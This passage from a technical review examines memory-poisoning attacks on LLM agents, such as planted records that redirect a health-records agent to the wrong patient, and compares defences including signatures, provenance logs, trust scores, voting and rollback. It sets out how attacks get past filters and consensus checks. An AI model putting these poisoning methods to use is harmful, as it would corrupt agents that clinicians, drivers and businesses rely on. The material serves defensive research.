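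Sharma tested this on 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company. When the attacker wrote false policies directly into the database, the attack succeeded 93 to 100% of the time without signatures and never with them. When the attacker was an ordinary user, the server signed the false records like any others, and the success rate stayed at 93 to 100%. Signatures would therefore stop an AgentPoison attacker who breaks into the store, but not a MINJA attacker. Changing the secret key also invalidates every earlier record.

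Sharma also offers a proof that no fixed filter can guarantee protection by judging content alone, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant text containing a false claim. As stated, the theorem is too broad, because a filter that rejects every record would keep out the planted one. But filters that look for odd wording do fail for the reason Sharma gives, and in the tests, a combination of three stopped none of the attacks that Sharma had written to evade them.

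An entry with a valid signature can still come from an untrusted source. If an agent summarizes a planted web page during a doctor's session, the summary is properly signed, but the signature doesn't identify the web page as its source. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore also logs which retrieved entries influenced each new one. If a chain of strong influence leads back to an untrusted source, the new entry stays untrusted, and the agent can't use it to justify a sensitive action. Of the three configurations tested, only this one reduced all three attacks to zero, and it added less than a millisecond per operation. The tests used a fixed harness that isolates the mechanism, so it is still unclear how well a working agent could estimate influence.

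*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* proposes SENTINEL, a defence that also combines provenance labels with tracking of untrusted input. SENTINEL adds a check for entries that imitate the agent's own reasoning.

### Scoring and approving records before storage

A trust score is meant to catch bad records even when an authorised user creates them. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a score from 0 to 1. The score depended on whether the record had dangerous commands in its code, was relevant to the question, gave the right answer, and contained text matching known attack phrases. Scores fell as records aged, and the search skipped any record below a threshold.

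They ran 101 attack questions against a health-records agent protected in this way. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, so nothing harmful entered the memory, but the agent also learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were planted. Every stored record had a perfect score of 1.0, so the retrieval threshold would not have removed any of them.

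This is a poor result for a defence that used the benchmark's answer key, which a hospital would not have. The 54 planted records also contained the label "Knowledge:", one of the phrases the paper's keyword check is supposed to look for, so that check evidently failed. Sunil and colleagues suggest testing a claim against the database itself. If a user claims in a question that a patient's data has moved to another number, software can look for evidence of the move.

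The same defence did better in a broader test. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 defences on 1,227 cases and ten models, including GPT-5. Some cases use a single record that is harmful on its face. In others, the harm comes from combining several records. For example, an attacker mentions on one occasion that there are two deployment environments, on another that the new one is faster, and on a third that it has a certain address. A third group uses dormant records, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end financial report, which do harm only in a particular situation. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the last column gives accuracy without an attack.

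| Defence | Single record | Combination | Dormant record | All | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Preference for reliable sources on retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Trust scores (Sunil and colleagues) | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 93.0% |
| Consistency check on writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
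| Language-model judge on writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Several methods combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

Checks on what the agent writes to memory work best against attacks contained in a single record, because all the harm is visible when the agent stores it. Preferring reliable sources helped little against these attacks but a lot against attacks split across several records, probably because a split attack fails if the search misses even one fragment. The scenes AgentPoison planted in Agent-Driver's memory are dormant, so a check at the time of writing could easily miss them.

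The combined defence lowered normal accuracy by less than one point. The drop may be larger for an agent like EHRAgent, which gets many questions wrong even without an attack and depends more on its examples.

A person could also approve each record before the agent may retrieve it. Unlike a drug order, a record can wait, so a reviewer could go through a day's records together. None of these studies measured how well reviewers would do. A swapped patient should be fairly easy to notice if the screen shows the patient number in the question beside the one in the program, but AgentPoison's driving records would be much harder to spot.

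### Voting among the retrieved records

When an agent puts all its retrieved records into one prompt, a single bad record can affect the whole answer. The agent can instead answer the question once with each record and take the majority answer. Suppose a clinician asks for patient A's latest potassium level, which is 5.9, and the agent retrieves five records. Planted records among the five lead the agent to patient B, whose level is 4.1.

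| Planted records | Five answers | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9, 5.9, 5.9, 5.9, 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 5.9, 5.9, 5.9, 4.1, 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.9, 5.9, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 | 4.1 |

The vote still works with two planted records but fails with three. With four retrieved records, as in EHRAgent, two planted ones can force a tie. With a single record, as in the version of Agent-Driver that Xiong and colleagues tested, there is nothing to compare it with. In their adaptation of a defence of this kind, Pan and colleagues skipped the check whenever only one record was available.

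The table also depends on the assumption that every sound record leads to the right answer. Voting protects an agent much less when it is unreliable. Suppose each sound record leads to the right answer only 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the wrong answers all differ. If two of the five records are planted, the right answer then wins outright in 22% of cases, ties in 43% and loses in 35%.

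Agent-Driver could choose among its 31 driving plans by vote and then generate one path for the winning plan. A driving agent can't safely average its answers, because if one path passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into the obstacle.

Sharma adds a vote to the signatures, using random groups of records instead of single ones. The agent finds the best-matching signed records, draws five of them at random, answers the question, and repeats this until it has five answers. If t of the m candidates are planted and each draw takes k, the chance that a draw contains no planted record is

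p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one planted record among 20, p is 0.75, so a quarter of the draws contain it. The attacker needs at least three of the five answers, and the chance that three or more draws contain the planted record is 10.4%. This is a ceiling on the attack's success, and it holds even if the model follows the planted record every time.

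| Candidates | Planted records | Ceiling | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The ceiling is reassuring only in the first row. MINJA's attacker asked 15 questions about each victim, and many of the resulting records could be among the best matches for a new question about that patient. However, Sharma tested an attack in which the agent wrote the bad record itself after a conversation with the attacker, and the full defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. On ordinary questions, the vote lowered accuracy from 90% to 85%, and the agent had to produce five answers to each question.

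How the software counts the answers also matters. Three correct answers might read "5.9", "5.9 mmol/L" and "the latest value was 5.9", while both planted ones read "4.1". A program that counts identical texts finds "4.1" twice and every other answer once, so it chooses "4.1" even though most of the answers say 5.9. In one run of 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when Sharma counted identical texts and 13.3% when a language model first sorted the same answers into correct, malicious and neither. In longer runs, the rate with sorting was 37.8%. A hospital's software would not know in advance which answer was malicious, so it would have to group answers by meaning. For a laboratory value, it could simply compare the numbers.

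### Comparing the reasoning behind each record

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning that each retrieved record produces. The base model first writes out how it would use each record to answer the question. The defence then reduces each explanation to a chain of things and relations, such as "patient A, has result, potassium". A record planted by MINJA might add the link "patient A, stored under, patient B", which the other chains lack. The defence scores how far each chain departs from the rest and drops any record that scores above a threshold.

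The defence also saves each rejected chain as a lesson. Before the agent acts, the defence compares the agent's plan with these lessons and makes the agent revise the plan if it closely matches one.

Wei and colleagues ran AgentPoison against EHRAgent with two base models and two encoders, DPR and REALM. Without a defence, the attack had its intended final effect in every test. The rate in the original experiment was 58.3%, so the set-ups evidently differed.

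| Base model and encoder | End-to-end success, defended | Normal accuracy, undefended | Normal accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3, DPR | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3, REALM | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95% with minimal loss of accuracy. On EHRAgent, the attack's success at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but its end-to-end success fell by 64 to 94%. The loss of accuracy ranged from nothing to almost 12 points. Memory had added only about seven points to EHRAgent's accuracy in the original tests, so in the first set-up a hospital might do as well by switching the memory off.

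Still, A-MemGuard did far better than having a language model inspect each record separately. With GPT-4o-mini, that simpler check halved the retrieval rate but left the attack's end-to-end success rate at 100%. Wei and colleagues also tested an attack modelled on MINJA, using examination questions instead of hospital records. A-MemGuard reduced that attack's success rate from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

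Retrieving more records made the defence stronger. With Llama 3 and DPR, going from two retrieved records to eight cut the attack's end-to-end success from 42.1% to 4.3% and raised normal accuracy from 46.8% to 66.0%. In the tests by Sunil and colleagues, where the agent did not compare records, retrieving more had helped the attacker. The difference makes sense if planted records are few. Each extra record is another chance for a planted one to reach the prompt, but most extra records are sound, and a defence that compares records benefits because they outnumber the planted one.

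The method fails when planted records are the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes an attack that floods the memory with consistent forgeries until they form the consensus and the genuine records look like exceptions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds that the method doesn't suit memories that store bare facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare. The programs EHRAgent stores do contain reasoning that can be compared.

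Sharma compared the vote with a defence in the style of A-MemGuard and found them about equally good against one planted record, with attack success of 8.0% for the vote and 3.8% for the A-MemGuard-style defence. In that defence, the model answers once with its memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two differ. The test used the policies of a fictional company, which no model could know without memory, so the defence always flagged the false policy. It would presumably have discarded a true one too. EHRAgent would lose less than most agents by falling back this way, because its memory adds so little.

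These protections take time. A-MemGuard explains each record and then extracts a chain from the explanation, which could add eight model calls for four records. Agent-Driver already needed ten replies to plan three seconds of driving.

### Checks on the output

A-MemGuard checks output by comparing plans with past lessons, but this contributed less to security than its comparison of records. With Llama 3 and DPR, removing the lessons raised end-to-end attack success from 36.2% to 40.6%, while removing both the lessons and the record comparison raised it to 71.3%. The lessons mattered more for normal accuracy, which fell from 63.8% to 38.3% without them.

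GuardAgent is a separate agent that checks another agent's actions against written safety rules, such as which staff may read which tables. Dong and colleagues argue, without testing it, that GuardAgent is unlikely to stop MINJA because the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else and the resulting reasoning looks plausible. The argument is convincing for access rules, since a clinician who may look up patient A may often look up patient B too. It is less convincing for a rule that compares the patient number in the question with the one in the program.

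### Snapshots, rollback and re-testing

An agent whose memory grows can behave differently over time even if nobody changes its weights, prompts or tools, so tests run before deployment may no longer reflect its behavior. To know which version of the agent they tested, developers need to record the versions of the memory bank, base model, prompts, tools and encoder. The encoder matters because changing it can change which records the search returns.

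*How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning*, a post by the memory-software vendor Vectorize, describes Agent Memory Guard, a program that the security organisation OWASP released in mid-2026. The program screens each read and write between an agent and its memory, and can allow, redact, quarantine or block an entry. It can also restore an earlier snapshot, which is a dated copy of the memory bank. It computes a fingerprint of stored entries to detect changes made without going through the agent, but this wouldn't reveal a bad record that the agent stored in the normal way, as in MINJA.

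Suppose a hospital discovers on 20 March that a planted record entered the memory on 3 March. Restoring the snapshot from 2 March would remove the record, but also everything the agent has learned since then. Deleting only the planted record would keep the rest, but copies may remain. *MemoryDojo* found that, with the refined instruction, 13% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned material from A-MEM retrieved only copies, so deleting the original would not have helped in those tasks. For Graphiti, the figure was 18%. With a log of influences like the one in MemLineage, the hospital could identify which later records to delete along with the original.

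Investigators first have to find the record responsible for a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues do this by removing retrieved records and running the question again. If r is the original response and r(−i) the response without record i, the influence of that record is

Δ(i) = d(r, r(−i))

where d measures how much the response changed. For two records, they calculate

Ω(i, j) = Δ(i) + Δ(j) − d(r, r(−i, −j))

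Let d be 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. If it takes both records to produce the wrong answer, removing either one corrects it, and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the records are copies and either is enough to produce the wrong answer, removing one changes nothing, and Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who removed records one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither copy mattered.

Deletion works well once the harmful records have been identified. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the kind of attack.

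A careless reviewer may also delete a good record. MemGuard, the system by Wang and colleagues that scores records throughout their life, can archive a doubtful record instead of deleting it and keep links between conflicting entries. The drawback in a hospital is that archives and snapshots can retain patient details after someone has deleted them from the live memory.

Before putting a new version of the memory into use, developers can test the agent on a fixed set of questions with the new version, the old version and no memory. The set has to be large because small differences in accuracy can be due to chance. For an agent that is right 59% of the time, the result on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. Using the same questions for every version reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

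Average accuracy is also a poor measure of targeted attacks, since MINJA and AgentPoison barely changed it. A better test would be to ask the agent, for each new record, a similar question about the same patient or drug and check that it looks up that patient or drug. Driving agents should be tested in a simulator as well as on recorded scenes.

A memory needs to be tested more than once, because an attack can still corrupt it after months without problems. In MemoryDojo's tests, planting the attacker's instruction halfway through a series of tasks generally weakened the attack but did not eliminate it.

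### Rules for medical devices and vehicles

Regulators have procedures for products whose software changes after approval, but did not design them for agent memory. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

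The guidance allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ between hospitals, both of which fit a growing memory bank. But it recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A plan to add up to 500 reviewed records a month might qualify if each new version must pass a fixed test, but a plan to store whatever clinicians ask probably would not. The guidance applies only if the agent counts as a medical device, and US law exempts some software that handles patient records or supports a clinician's own judgement.

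UN Regulation No. 156 requires car manufacturers to maintain a management system for software updates. It applies in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. Manufacturers must keep track of software versions and assess whether an update affects any system that needed approval, such as the brakes. The regulation counts data as part of software and defines an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version.

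A new collection of driving scenes for Agent-Driver would arguably be such a package. The definition fits less well if a car adds its own drives to its memory, as DiLu does in simulation, because the car receives no package. A manufacturer could avoid this uncertainty by collecting new records centrally, testing them, and sending them to its cars as a numbered version.
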